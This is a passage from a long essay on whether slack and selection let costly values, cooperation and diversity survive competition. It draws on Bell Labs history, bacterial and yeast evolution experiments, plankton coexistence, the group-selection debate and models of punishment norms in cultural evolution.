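That proviso is the basis of the best-known objection to Alexander's example. A commenter argued that the three-part eye is misleading because it has only one dimension, from no eye to a whole eye. A real genome can change in hundreds of thousands of ways at every step, and almost none of them lead towards an eye. With nothing to guide it, a lineage would wander among more possibilities than there are atoms in the universe and never reach a complete eye, however much slack it had. According to the commenter, the hard part is finding the right direction, and the small benefits of partial eyes matter because they steer evolution that way.

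The valley example supports much of this. If the first mutation raised fitness by 1% instead of lowering it, it would soon spread to the whole population, and the finished form would take hold after roughly 2,000 generations. The wait is about 34,000 generations when the first mutation is neutral, so removing the penalty speeds the crossing much less than replacing it with a small advantage. The mutation rates are also low because there are so many possible mutations. If a tenth of newborns carry a mutation, and it is equally likely to be any one of 100,000, each particular mutation has the one-in-a-million rate used in the table. Removing the 1% penalty speeds the crossing about thirtyfold. Making both useful mutations five or six times as likely would have about the same effect, and a breeder who knew which mutations to look for could speed it far more.

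The objection is strongest when there is only one good destination. The eye was one of a vast number of improvements that could have evolved, and a wandering lineage is more likely to find a good form when many are nearby. Another commenter noted a related result from machine learning. In a space with many dimensions, dead ends are rarer than people expect, because a form is stuck only if every possible change makes it worse. This helps wandering lineages, but it also weakens the case for slack, because a population with an uphill route has less need to cross a valley.

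The objector applied the same reasoning to research, arguing that a manager who funds projects indiscriminately will mostly get useless ones, so Bell Labs and Xerox must have succeeded largely because they aimed their research at their own businesses. Someone suggested in reply that Bell Labs put some pressure on people to be useful but focused mainly on hiring researchers with ability and good taste. The objector answered that careful hiring is another way of filtering out bad directions. Someone else mentioned a principle associated with Xerox's laboratory, that funders should provide a vision and let researchers choose their own goals.

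A later comment quoted an account, probably by Bell Labs president James Fisk, of how the lab worked. Researchers could follow their interests for a while, and if their work looked promising, others joined them. If it didn't, their managers eventually asked them to return to the lab's main work or leave. New recruits had less freedom than senior staff, and even a top researcher such as Karl Jansky, who discovered radio waves from the Milky Way, had to move to other work.

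On this account, Bell Labs combined slack with considerable direction. Its managers chose people carefully, gave them time and watched the results. This fits Alexander's preference for a middle course, but it implies that slack was only one cause of the lab's success. Jansky's case also shows how direction can go wrong, since his discovery founded radio astronomy, one of the achievements Alexander praises Bell Labs for.

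### Experiments and company records

Biologists have tested a form of slack in bacteria. Joshua Nahum, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues (2015) let *Escherichia coli* evolve in many small subpopulations. In some experiments, bacteria could migrate freely among the subpopulations, so a successful strain soon reached all of them. In the others, the researchers restricted migration, so successful strains spread slowly. The populations with free migration improved faster at first, but those with restricted migration later overtook them in average fitness and accumulated more mutations.

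They explain that distant subpopulations had time to explore different ways of improving before the best early strain displaced them. This supports the claim that shelter from the current leader can eventually produce a fitter form. It doesn't show that weaker competition is enough, because bacteria within each subpopulation still competed with one another. Nor did a lineage need to pass through a less fit form, since different groups could improve in different ways. The benefit came from searching in several directions at once. This partly answers the objection about direction, because the right direction doesn't have to be known in advance if different parts of a population can try many.

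Alexander relies on famous cases for his evidence about human organisations. AT&T's monopoly paid for Bell Labs, which produced the transistor, the laser and the Unix operating system. Xerox, which dominated photocopying, developed laser printing and the modern graphical interface. He admits that monopolies can also stagnate, and that Xerox was not the first to bring the personal computer to market. A commenter pointed out that such lists are biased, because a monopoly gets the credit for everything its industry invents. Ten firms that each make two inventions a year produce twice as many as a monopoly that makes ten, but the monopoly looks more impressive.

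Alexander's example of too little slack is the retailer Sears, whose head, Eddie Lampert, made its departments trade with one another like rival firms. Critics blame this for much of the company's collapse. Sears is only one company, in a declining line of business, so its collapse is weak evidence for a general rule.

Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati (1996) compared departments in two multinational companies more systematically. They measured slack by asking managers how much output would fall if a department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack and lower at both ends (an inverted U). Nohria and Gulati suggest that departments without slack don't have the resources to experiment, while those with too much continue bad projects for too long. This pattern matches Alexander's prediction, but the evidence is correlational. Departments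 might gain slack because they innovate well, and managers may misjudge how much slack they have.

University breaks are closer to a natural experiment, because students get the time off whether or not they have good ideas. Agrawal, Catalini and colleagues (2018), in *Slack Time and Innovation*, found that the number of new projects on Kickstarter, a public fundraising website, rose sharply when nearby universities were on break. They attribute much of the rise to time for routine work, such as preparing the campaign, and less to time for having ideas. Slack here seems mainly to have helped people finish things they already wanted to do.

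## Does selection preserve cooperation and diversity? The evidence from biology

Bacteria that evolved in partly separated subpopulations ended up fitter than those that mixed freely, but the pessimists worry more about who loses than about how fit the winners become. They expect hard competition to leave only the most efficient kind, which will devote no resources to anyone else. Biologists have studied both predictions for decades, and each fails in many cases, usually for identifiable reasons.

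### Why one competitor does not always take over

In the farming valley, playing music reduced a household's number of children by 1%, however many households played. Suppose instead that the effect depends on how many families play. When almost every family plays, another fiddler only reduces the grain harvest, and musical families raise 1% fewer children than the rest. When hardly any play, the few fiddlers are fed at every wedding, and their families raise 1% more. If the effect changes evenly between these extremes, the share of musical families settles at half and returns there after any disturbance.

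This is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant does better the rarer it is. It protects a variant only if the variant's disadvantage becomes an advantage when it is rare. If the musicians' disadvantage shrank from 1% to 0.2% as they became scarce, they would still disappear, but more slowly.

In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, the ecologist Hutchinson (1961) asked how tens of species of floating algae could share a small volume of lake or ocean water when they all needed much the same materials. Nutrients are so scarce in summer that competition must be severe. According to the competitive exclusion principle, one species should have eliminated the others.

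The principle holds because each species needs a minimum concentration of the scarce nutrient for its births to balance its deaths. The species that needs least keeps growing until it has reduced the nutrient to its own minimum, and at that level every other species dies faster than it reproduces. More generally, *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems* (Kang, Niu and Wang, 2024) explains that a steady state can't contain more kinds of consumer than kinds of resource. Yet the sunlit ocean has more than 150,000 species of plankton, not counting bacteria.

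Hutchinson's main answer was that the water never reaches a steady state. He compared the time one species takes to replace another with the time the seasons take to change the conditions. Bacteria in a laboratory finish competing before anything changes. Birds live for several years, so each species has to cope with the whole range of conditions. Algae reproduce in days or weeks, and the season changes before any species has replaced the others.

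Hutchinson recognised that if changing conditions keep altering which species has the advantage, bad luck should eliminate species one after another. But sediments from Linsley Pond in Connecticut show that several of the same algae lived together for centuries or longer. Two species can also coexist if a predator holds back only one of them, or if one depends on vitamins that the other releases. Hutchinson doubted that such arrangements could explain the coexistence of tens of species.

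Later explanations include patchy water, viruses and populations that fluctuate chaotically. *Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* distinguishes "equalising" mechanisms, which slow extinction by making competitors more alike in fitness, from "stabilising" mechanisms, which let a species recover when it becomes rare. Only stabilising mechanisms can preserve a species indefinitely. This distinction matters for values too. Reducing the fitness lost to music from 1% to 0.1% is equalising, while the wedding feasts are stabilising.

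Viruses can be stabilising if they hold a species back more as it becomes denser, an effect that *Density Dependence Promotes Species Coexistence and Provides a Unifying Explanation* examines. Weather can also be stabilising. Kang and colleagues describe three decades of records from a Kansas prairie, where year-to-year differences in climate helped each of three dominant grasses to grow when it was scarce. In all such cases, each species must limit its own growth more than it limits the growth of the others.

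Hutchinson accepted that competitive exclusion follows from its assumptions, so where the prediction failed, he looked for an assumption that was wrong. We should examine the pessimists' argument in the same way. Its arithmetic is sound, but the plankton, which Millidge also cites, show that a competitor's disadvantage often changes as it becomes rare and that rivals often occupy different niches.

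### Two ways of living in one flask

The ocean has many niches, some of them hard to detect, but Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which began in 1988, has very few. Each day, researchers move about 1% of each of twelve populations into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. *The Forever Experiment* reports a total of more than 80,000 generations.

After about 6,000 generations, one population split into two types, named L and S for their large and small colonies. L grows about 20% faster on glucose, but it releases acetate as it grows and is slow to switch to eating it when the glucose runs out. S switches sooner and lives partly on the acetate L releases. Each type gains when it is rare, because the supply of acetate depends on how common L is.

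Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (2023) report in *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* that the two types have coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. They tested the explanation by changing the bacteria's food. When they supplied extra acetate, S no longer depended on L, and L died out. L also disappeared when they replaced the glucose with glycerol, on which the bacteria release no acetate.

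Such splits are common. *Quantifying the local adaptive landscape of a nascent bacterial community* (Ascensao, Wetmore and colleagues, 2023) reports that nine of the twelve populations evolved two lineages that coexisted for tens of thousands of generations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* reports only that lineages coexisted for over 10,000 generations in some populations.

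The variety is also fairly limited. In Mukherjee and colleagues' computer model, adding a third strain always led to the loss of one of the three. Across 10,000 runs from different starting points, the model kept arriving at the same two growth rates. The flask offers two ways to live, and two types of bacteria use them. A third type would need a third source of food, and valuing a different way of life would not remove that need.

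In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues (2025) competed strains carrying beneficial mutations from the early years of Lenski's experiment. Relative fitness depended on frequency in about 80% of the pairs, and in about 75% a strain did worse against its rival as it became more common. This frequency dependence was seldom enough to save a losing strain.

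Much of this happens because the glucose runs out sooner when a fast-growing strain is common, which leaves it less time to outgrow its rival. This shrinks the advantage but can't reverse it. The researchers found only two pairs in which the advantage clearly changed sign, so that both strains might persist. In their simulations, the changing advantage usually delayed the spread of a winning mutation by hundreds of generations. Someone who assumed a fixed 1% disadvantage in this kind of competition would often predict the right winner but misjudge how long it would take to win.

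### Rock, paper, scissors

Variety can also last when each competitor beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors. Some *E. coli* make a toxin, called colicin, that kills sensitive strains. Sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones, because the mutations that keep the toxin out also make it harder to take in food. Resistant bacteria outgrow the toxin-makers, because they avoid the burden of carrying the toxin genes.

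In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues grew the three strains together for a week, or about 66 generations. All three survived on an undisturbed plate. They formed patches whose borders kept moving, as toxin-makers advanced on sensitive bacteria and resistant bacteria advanced on toxin-makers. In a shaken flask, the toxin reached sensitive bacteria everywhere and their numbers collapsed. The resistant strain then outgrew the toxin-makers and was soon the only one the researchers could detect.

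Unlike the plate, the flask was both liquid and mixed. To separate the two effects, the researchers grew the strains on plates but scrambled the pattern each day when they moved the bacteria to a fresh plate. The result was much the same as in the flask, so the mixing was responsible. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, adds that toxin-makers in a mixed population share the benefit of killing with bacteria that did not contribute to it, whereas toxin-makers on a surface can move into the space they have cleared.

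The researchers stopped after a week because many sensitive bacteria had mutated into new resistant strains, some of which might be less handicapped than the original resistant strain. Separation preserved three fixed strategies for 66 generations, but the experiment did not test whether the cycle would survive further evolution.

### Molecules that lost almost everything

The best laboratory example of what Alexander fears is a 1967 experiment by the biochemist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues. They put the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria in a tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of chemical building blocks. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, allowing less time for copying as the experiment went on.

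In nature this RNA has to get into a cell and direct the making of new viruses, but in the tube it only had to be copied quickly. Shorter molecules take less time to copy, so selection removed the parts that had no use in the tube. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and could no longer infect anything.

Spiegelman's RNA could lose so much because the researchers supplied the enzyme that copied it. In 2022 Ryo Mizuuchi, Taro Furubayashi and Norikazu Ichihashi reported a long experiment in tiny droplets, using RNA that carried instructions for its own copying enzyme. Molecules without those instructions appeared and relied on enzymes encoded by other molecules. These parasites did not take over. The population became a fairly stable network of five lineages, including parasites and one lineage whose enzyme helped to copy all the others.

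The two experiments differed in what the surroundings provided. Spiegelman's molecules were given everything they needed, so any contribution they made was wasted. In the later experiment, a droplet containing only parasites produced nothing. Bostrom's outsourcers resemble Spiegelman's molecules, because someone else's module does whatever they have stopped doing for themselves. They would avoid the same loss only in abilities that no one could buy more cheaply.

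### Helping relatives and returning favours

Providing an enzyme that others can use is a simple form of cooperation. Biologists have two standard explanations of how such cooperation can evolve, and neither requires foresight or good intentions.

One is kinship. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is one half for full siblings. Giving up one child to help a sister therefore spreads the gene for helping if she can raise more than two extra children as a result. For a stranger, *r* is zero, and no benefit is large enough.

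The other explanation is reciprocity, which Millidge relies on. Plain tit-for-tat answers every cheat with a cheat, without the forgiveness he recommends. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and many readers took it to be the best strategy in general.

Axelrod's results show that how well a strategy does depends on the others it meets. Tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two cheats in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. Someone entered it in the second, and it came twenty-fourth because other entries took advantage of its slowness to retaliate.

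Tit-for-tat also handles mistakes badly. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to each player per round and mutual cheating 1, while a cheat gets 5 from a cooperator, who gets nothing. If one of two tit-for-tat players cheats by accident, they take turns cheating each other, and their average falls from 3 to 2.5. With occasional mistakes over a long game, the average falls to 2.25. Forgiveness repairs this but creates another weakness. Where everyone is cooperating, players who never retaliate do as well as those who would retaliate, so drift can make them common, and cheats can then invade.

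This gives some support to Millidge's view that indignation needs a continuing threat of cheating. It also shows why reciprocity works poorly in large groups. If someone in a group of a hundred stops contributing because one member cheats, they also punish the other ninety-eight.

### Two groups of a hundred

Multilevel selection offers an explanation of cooperation that applies to larger groups. Selection acts both among individuals within groups and among the groups themselves, and the two levels can favour opposite traits.

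Suppose two groups have 100 members each. The first contains 80 cooperators and the second 20. Each member leaves 1 + 2*p* offspring, where *p* is the share of cooperators in its group, minus 0.2 if it cooperates. Offspring inherit their parents' behaviour and stay in the same group.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
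| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Cooperators in the next generation | 192 of 244 | 24 of 136 | 216 of 380 |
| Their share | 78.7% | 17.6% | 56.8% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group, yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 56.8%, because most cooperators are in the first group, which grows much faster than the second.

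The gain does not last. If the groups keep growing by the same rule, the overall share of cooperators reaches 70% after five generations. By then about 96% of the population belongs to the first group, so little difference between groups remains for selection to act on. The share of cooperators within that group keeps falling, and the overall share drops below half after sixteen generations and to about 13% after thirty.

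Cooperation can last only if something keeps making groups differ in their share of cooperators. New groups might begin with a few founders who happen to be alike, or cooperators might seek one another out. Merging everyone and dividing them at random into large groups would not be enough, because all the groups would have nearly the same share.

Frank (2025), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, measures this difference by the fraction of a trait's total variation that lies between groups, and shows that this fraction is also the relatedness within groups. In the example, it starts at 36%. Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness times the benefit is 0.36 × 2, or 0.72, which is well above the cost of 0.2, so cooperation spreads. In random groups of a hundred, the fraction is only about 1%, so the product falls to about 0.02 and cooperation declines.

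The frequency of competition also matters. Competition among neighbours often outweighs competition between groups simply because it happens more often. In another of Frank's models, individuals divide their effort between fighting neighbours for a share and making the group more productive. If half the variation lies between groups, and groups compete as often as individuals do, selection favours devoting half of all effort to fighting. If groups compete only a tenth as often, the figure rises to 91%.

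### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued for more than sixty years about whether selection can preserve cooperation. Much of the dispute began with a careless argument by V. C. Wynne-Edwards, who proposed in 1962 that animals limit their breeding to keep their group from exhausting its food. John Maynard Smith and George Williams replied that an animal that ignored the limit would leave more offspring than its restrained neighbours, so the benefit to the group could not by itself explain the restraint.

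David Sloan Wilson, who has defended group selection since the 1970s, divides Williams's case into two claims in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts* (2024). The first is that a trait can evolve for the good of a group only through selection among groups, and that selection within groups tends to undermine it. The second is that selection among groups is almost always too weak to matter. Wilson accepts the first claim and thinks evidence has refuted the second.

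Many critics instead regard the supposed cases of group selection as kin selection described differently. Part of that dispute is unnecessary, because in Frank's basic model "relatives help one another" and "groups of cooperators do better" describe the same result. Krupp (2024), in *Three Paths Through the Levels of Selection*, replies that two descriptions can give the same total and still imply different causes. He illustrates this with a toy that sorts marbles by size. If all the small marbles are grey, the toy also separates the colours, but colour does not cause the sorting. A group may likewise prosper because its members have traits that selection favoured for some other reason.

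Some of the disagreement is also about words. An act that reduces a helper's success relative to the rest of the group may still raise the helper's total number of offspring. Wilson's side can call such an act altruistic, while Hamilton's followers would call it selfish or mutually beneficial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005, revised 2024) distinguishes four questions that people confuse in this debate. Two of them are whether selection acts on groups and whether groups have evolved adaptations of their own, and experiments can show the first without showing the second.

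The dispute over the mathematics has therefore become much calmer, but biologists still disagree about causes and about how often group selection is strong in nature. Binghamton University's *Beyond ‘survival’ of the fittest* describes a review of 280 studies, with subjects ranging from viruses to humans, that found selection acting on several levels at once. Several of the reviewers are long-standing advocates of the idea, and a count of studies doesn't show how strong the effect usually is.

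Both sides accept that the benefits of cooperation have to go disproportionately to other cooperators. For the survival of values, this condition matters more than the choice of vocabulary.

### Beetles, hens and water striders

One of the reviewers, Michael Wade, ran a famous test of group selection in the 1970s. He kept flour beetles in many separate groups. In one treatment he founded each new generation of groups from the largest existing groups, and in another from the smallest.

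Wade selected for both large and small groups, and the treatments diverged, as Binghamton University explains. This was a clear response to group selection, though popular accounts often say that the experiment produced only cannibalism. Beetles in the small-group treatment did evolve to eat eggs. Wade's procedure rewarded small groups, and eating eggs is one way to keep a group small.

William Muir tried two ways of breeding caged hens for egg production. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, he got hyper-aggressive birds, because the best layers had succeeded by bullying their cagemates, and total egg production fell. When he bred instead from all the hens in the most productive cages, the birds became docile, and production per cage rose by 160% in five generations.

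In both experiments, the experimenters chose which groups would reproduce in every generation. Wild groups seldom compete so regularly. Wilson describes a more natural case in water striders, insects that live on the surface of ponds and streams. Within a group, aggressive males mate more often than passive ones. But aggressive males harass females and keep them from feeding and laying eggs, so groups whose males are mostly passive produce more young.

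When Wilson's student Omar Eldakar let the insects move freely, females left groups that contained aggressive males and gathered around passive ones. This helped to maintain differences between groups, which the two groups of a hundred lacked. As a result, passive males persist without displacing aggressive ones, although every group would do better without aggressive males.

### Cheats, and yeast that stick together

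Microbes reproduce quickly enough for researchers to watch cheats invade. Some *Pseudomonas fluorescens* bacteria make a glue that holds them together in a mat on the surface of a liquid, where there is more oxygen. In 2003 Paul and Katrina Rainey found that bacteria which made no glue appeared within these mats and spread, because they got the oxygen without using energy to make glue. As they multiplied, the mats became weaker and more likely to collapse.

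Cheats do not always win so completely. Baker's yeast releases an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars it can eat. In 2009 Jeff Gore and colleagues found that about 99% of the simpler sugar drifts away to other cells. Cheats, which don't make the enzyme, do well when makers are common. When makers are rare, the 1% they keep is enough to give them the advantage. This frequency dependence lets the two types coexist, so cooperation survives.

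Another experiment with yeast shows how to exclude cheats more thoroughly. In work reported in 2012, William Ratcliff and colleagues let tubes of yeast stand each day and kept only the cells that sank fastest. Clusters sink faster than single cells. Within sixty days, the yeast had evolved to stay attached after dividing, forming branched clusters, which the researchers called snowflakes. A snowflake reproduces when a branch breaks off.

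This way of growing keeps relatedness high. All the cells in a branch descend from the cell at its base, so a mutant soon ends up in clusters made up almost entirely of its own descendants. If the mutation makes cells grow at the cluster's expense, most of the harm falls on cells that carry it. This protects the cluster without any cell having to recognise or punish cheats. The same principle protects most animals, whose bodies grow from a single fertilised egg.

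In 2023 the group reported that, after 600 rounds of selection, the snowflakes had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. Their cells had grown long and entangled, which made the clusters much tougher. A 2025 paper reported that the yeast had duplicated its whole genome within the first fifty days and kept the extra copies for about a thousand days. Biologists had expected such duplications to be unstable, but here they produced larger cells and therefore larger clusters, which selection favoured.

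Cooperation and variety can also arise together. In 2024 Rozenn Pineau and colleagues reported that one population of snowflake yeast had divided into small clusters, which grow faster, and large clusters, which are better at surviving the daily sinking test. The two types have coexisted for about 4,300 generations. The cells within each cluster cooperate almost perfectly, while the clusters compete hard with one another.

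### When whole species pay for competition

Species, like groups, may fail because their members compete too hard. Maria João Fernandes Martins and colleagues looked for evidence of this in 93 fossil species of ostracods, small crustaceans with hinged shells, that lived between 84 and 66 million years ago in what is now Mississippi. The shape of a male's shell shows roughly how much he invested in competing for mates. Species whose males invested most were about ten times as likely to go extinct as those whose males invested least.

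In *For the Good of the Species*, Turchin, who studies cultural evolution, calls this a clear example of multilevel selection. He thinks competition among males pushes investment up within each species and extinction removes the species that go too far, so most species stay somewhere in between. He notes that the paper doesn't mention multilevel selection. The link between investment and extinction is also a correlation, and something else about these species may have made them vulnerable.

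Timing is another problem, because males compete in every generation and species rarely die out. Frank has a version of his model for such cases, though he warns that it greatly simplifies evolution on this scale. In this version, if species compete a thousand times less often than individuals, selection at the two levels balances only when 99.9% of the variation lies between species.

A commenter on Turchin's essay pointed out that differences between the sexes seem to respond very slowly to selection within a species, which Turchin called a very important observation. In humans, by one estimate, selection changes average height about sixty times faster than it changes the gap in height between men and women. If males in one species of ostracod had little inherited variation in how much they invested, selection among them would have been weak, and extinction could have mattered more.

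### Cooperation that pays and values that don't

These cases show that selection does not always end in a single, purely selfish winner. They are weaker evidence that values which reduce fitness can survive, because most of the survivors were not at a disadvantage overall. When L and S have settled into a stable mixture, both leave the same number of descendants per day. In the two groups of a hundred, cooperation was a disadvantage within each group but an advantage across the population, and it declined once it lost that overall advantage.

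So a value that harms the individual who holds it can spread if enough of the benefit reaches others who hold it too. Loyalty to kin and to fellow cooperators meets that condition fairly often. Concern for cattle or for distant generations, which Millidge's conditions also leave unexplained, usually doesn't. If such concern reduces its holders' fitness, these experiments give no reason to expect selection to preserve it. It would need to bring its holders some other advantage, such as a good reputation, or they would need to belong to a group whose rules compensate them for the loss.

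## Can groups keep norms that cost individuals? The evidence from cultural evolution

Human groups often reward people for following norms that would otherwise leave them worse off, or punish them for refusing. People learn these norms through teaching and example, so a norm can spread even if those who follow it have few children. Since the 1970s, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have studied how far this cultural transmission frees human values from natural selection, and what kinds of selection take its place.

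### Children and converts

Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2003) treat culture as a second system of inheritance, similar to the genetic one but with many differences. For example, a child gets all her genes from two parents at conception, but she can learn a song from an aunt, a teacher or a stranger, and later give it up for a better one.

People also choose whom to copy. *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution*, Irons's critical essay on Boyd and Richerson's theory, lists three habits the theory relies on: imitating people of high status, whatever is most common, and whatever seems to work best. Imitating what is most common, called conformism, helps groups stay different from one another because newcomers adopt local ways instead of diluting them. Imitating people of high status can spread customs that had nothing to do with anyone's success. For example, people may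 take up the fiddle because the richest farmer in the valley plays it.

A person's fitness depends on having children, so it has to be measured separately from a norm's fitness, which depends on how many people hold the norm later. A music teacher with no children may pass her love of music to several hundred pupils. Boyd and Richerson suggest that selection on culture could even favour norms that lead people to put competing for influential posts ahead of having a family.

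For a norm that couples share, a simple sum gives the number of holders in the next generation for each holder today:

(children per couple ÷ 2) × share of children who keep the norm + outsiders recruited per holder

Some invented figures show how far the two kinds of fitness can diverge.

| | Children per couple | Share who keep the norm | Outsiders recruited per holder | Holders in the next generation, per holder today |
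|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celibate order | 0 | – | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Small families, much imitated | 1.6 | 90% | 0.4 | 1.12 |
| Large families, many leave | 4 | 45% | 0 | 0.90 |
| Large families, few leave | 6 | 85% | 0 | 2.55 |

The celibate order grows even though its members have no biological fitness. Members of the third group have twice as many children as they need to replace themselves, but the group still shrinks.

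Recruitment has a limit, however, because recruits are born to parents outside the order. Suppose couples outside the order average 2.2 children. Each generation of 1,000 outsiders then has 1,100 children, of whom 100 can join the order without reducing the number of outsiders. The order can hold steady at about 9% of the population. If it regularly recruits a larger share of each generation, the number of outsiders falls, and so does the supply of future recruits.

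### A rule that enforces itself

Groups can punish members as well as recruit them. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled people who meet repeatedly in a group. In each round, everyone first decides whether to contribute to a common project and then whether to punish anyone. Members can therefore punish a cheat without withdrawing from the project, as they would have to under tit-for-tat, which makes tit-for-tat weak in large groups.

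Suppose a group has ten members. Contributing lowers a member's payoff by 1 and produces benefits worth 3, shared equally among all ten, so a contributor gets back only 0.3. If everyone contributes, each member gains a net 2 per round. Punishing someone lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.5 and the target's by 2. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, which means nine more rounds on average.

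In a hypothetical group of ten, one person is a punisher and the other nine contribute only after being punished. In the first round the punisher contributes alone, punishes all nine, and ends up 5.2 behind. Everyone contributes from then on, and the punisher finishes with an average total of 12.8. Punishing is worthwhile, because without a punisher everyone would get nothing. But the other nine finish with 16.3 each, because they get the same benefits without having to punish anyone. One of them would finish with only 13.6 by becoming a second punisher, so none of them has a reason to switch.

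People who contribute but leave the punishing to others do better than those who punish, which is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers in the 1992 model can therefore increase at first but can't exceed a modest share of the population. With these figures, a lone punisher no longer makes a net gain once the group has more than 35 members.

Boyd and Richerson's other result avoids this problem. They imagined "moralists", who contribute and punish anyone who fails to contribute or to punish. Once all ten members are moralists, someone who refuses to contribute saves 0.7 but loses 18 to nine punishers. Someone who contributes but doesn't punish an offender saves 0.5 but loses at least 16, so punishing is in each member's own interest.

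Punishing also takes very little effort, because hardly anyone breaks the rule. If each member slips once in a hundred rounds, punishing the others' slips lowers a member's payoff by about 0.05 per round. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) points out that punishing reduces payoffs less as offenders become rarer, whereas contributing reduces them by the same amount however common it is. Henrich and Boyd use the same fact to explain how punishment might become established without an endless chain of punishers. When the loss from punishing is this small, even a weak tendency to copy the majority can outweigh the temptation to leave it to others.

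The words "or anything else" in the title cover rules that require useless contributions. If contributing costs 1 and benefits no one, a person who refuses saves 1 and still loses 18, so the rule is as stable as before. It would be stable even if every contribution did harm. The fact that a norm has lasted, or that everyone in a society upholds it, is therefore no evidence that it is good for them. *The Puzzle of Prosociality* (Gintis 2001) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which people tend to move towards norms with higher payoffs. Even there, a norm that makes both the individual and the group worse off can be stable.

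Such a system could protect music in the farming valley. Suppose neighbours refuse to lend an ox to any household that doesn't play at the harvest festival, or to any household that lends one to an offender. If being unable to borrow an ox reduces a family's number of children by more than 1%, musical households are no longer at a disadvantage within the valley, because families that give up music do worse. But the valley as a whole is still at a disadvantage compared with the next one, where nobody plays and everyone lends oxen freely.

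### Whether people punish like this

Laboratory experiments show that people will enforce harmful rules. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), volunteers played a game in which every contribution made the contributor and the group poorer. When they could punish one another, they contributed more and ended up worse off. In a second experiment, most people judged it inappropriate not to contribute, even though contributing nothing was best for everyone.

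Punishment can also work against cooperation directly. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann and two colleagues reported on a public goods game played in sixteen societies. Cooperation was high where people punished only those who gave little. It stayed low in some places where people also punished those who gave a lot.

But people seem to punish cheating, not just any departure from what is common. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024) describes experiments in which either most of a player's partners cooperated or most cheated. If punishment served mainly to enforce conformity, players surrounded by cheats should have punished the few cooperators. But they punished cooperators much less often than players surrounded by cooperators punished cheats. Real enforcement may therefore favour cooperative norms more than the 1992 model suggests. Being able to leave would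 also favour cooperative norms, since threats can't keep people in an arrangement if they would be better off leaving.

A more basic objection is that costly punishment may be largely a product of the laboratory. Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, accepts that it raises cooperation there, but finds little ethnographic or historical evidence that ordinary people outside the laboratory sustain cooperation by punishing one another at a loss to themselves. This weakens the evidence from experiments in which a player pays real money to fine a stranger, but it is less of a problem for the moralists. Their system works best when punishers lose little by punishing, and they usually lose little by shunning someone, because the whole community shares the effort.

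Sarah Mathew and Boyd described one such case in 2011. The Turkana, a people of about a million in northern Kenya, have no central authority, yet they mount cattle raids that average about 300 men, most of whom are not close relatives. Raids account for around half of men's deaths, so men have a strong incentive to stay home, and Turkana communities counter it by punishing cowards and deserters. Group loyalty can also harm outsiders. Turkana warriors approve of taking animals from other peoples but condemn taking them from other Turkana.

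Foot-binding crippled girls in China for many centuries, and families kept it up because a daughter with natural feet might not find a husband. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) argues that it ended within about a generation once families joined associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. In his account, many parents would gladly have stopped earlier if others had too. A norm like this can look like a deeply held value even when many of the people who follow it would prefer to give it up together.

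### Selection among cultures

If punishment can stabilise many different norms, neighbouring groups may settle on different ones through historical accident. Norms that help a group can then spread at the expense of others, a process called cultural group selection. A group with such norms may grow faster or win wars, outsiders may copy it, or people may move there. An experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues (2006) showed this kind of migration. Most participants at first chose a community without punishment over one that allowed it. After seeing how the two fared, nearly all moved to the one with punishment, where contributions were high.

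This differs from the two groups of a hundred in the previous section, where the share of cooperators fell inside both groups in every generation. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) explains that competition among groups is especially effective when each group could settle into either full cooperation or none. Competition then only has to favour the groups that have settled on cooperation, rather than repeatedly reverse a decline in cooperation inside each group.

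This kind of selection also has more variation between groups to act on in culture than in genes. By the version of Hamilton's rule in the previous section, if 1% of the variation lies between groups, a costly act spreads only if its benefit is more than a hundred times its cost. If 10% does, the benefit need only be more than ten times the cost. Adrian Bell and two colleagues (2009) compared answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data and found that neighbouring groups differed about ten times as much in culture as in genes. But some of the cultural difference may reflect wealth or local conditions rather than inherited norms.

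Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) give the best-known estimate of how fast cultural group selection works in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*. They used anthropologists' reports of warfare in New Guinea to calculate how often local groups disappeared. The rates ranged from about 2% to 31% of groups per generation. Defeated groups often broke up as their members took refuge with relatives and friends elsewhere, so "disappeared" does not usually mean that everyone died.

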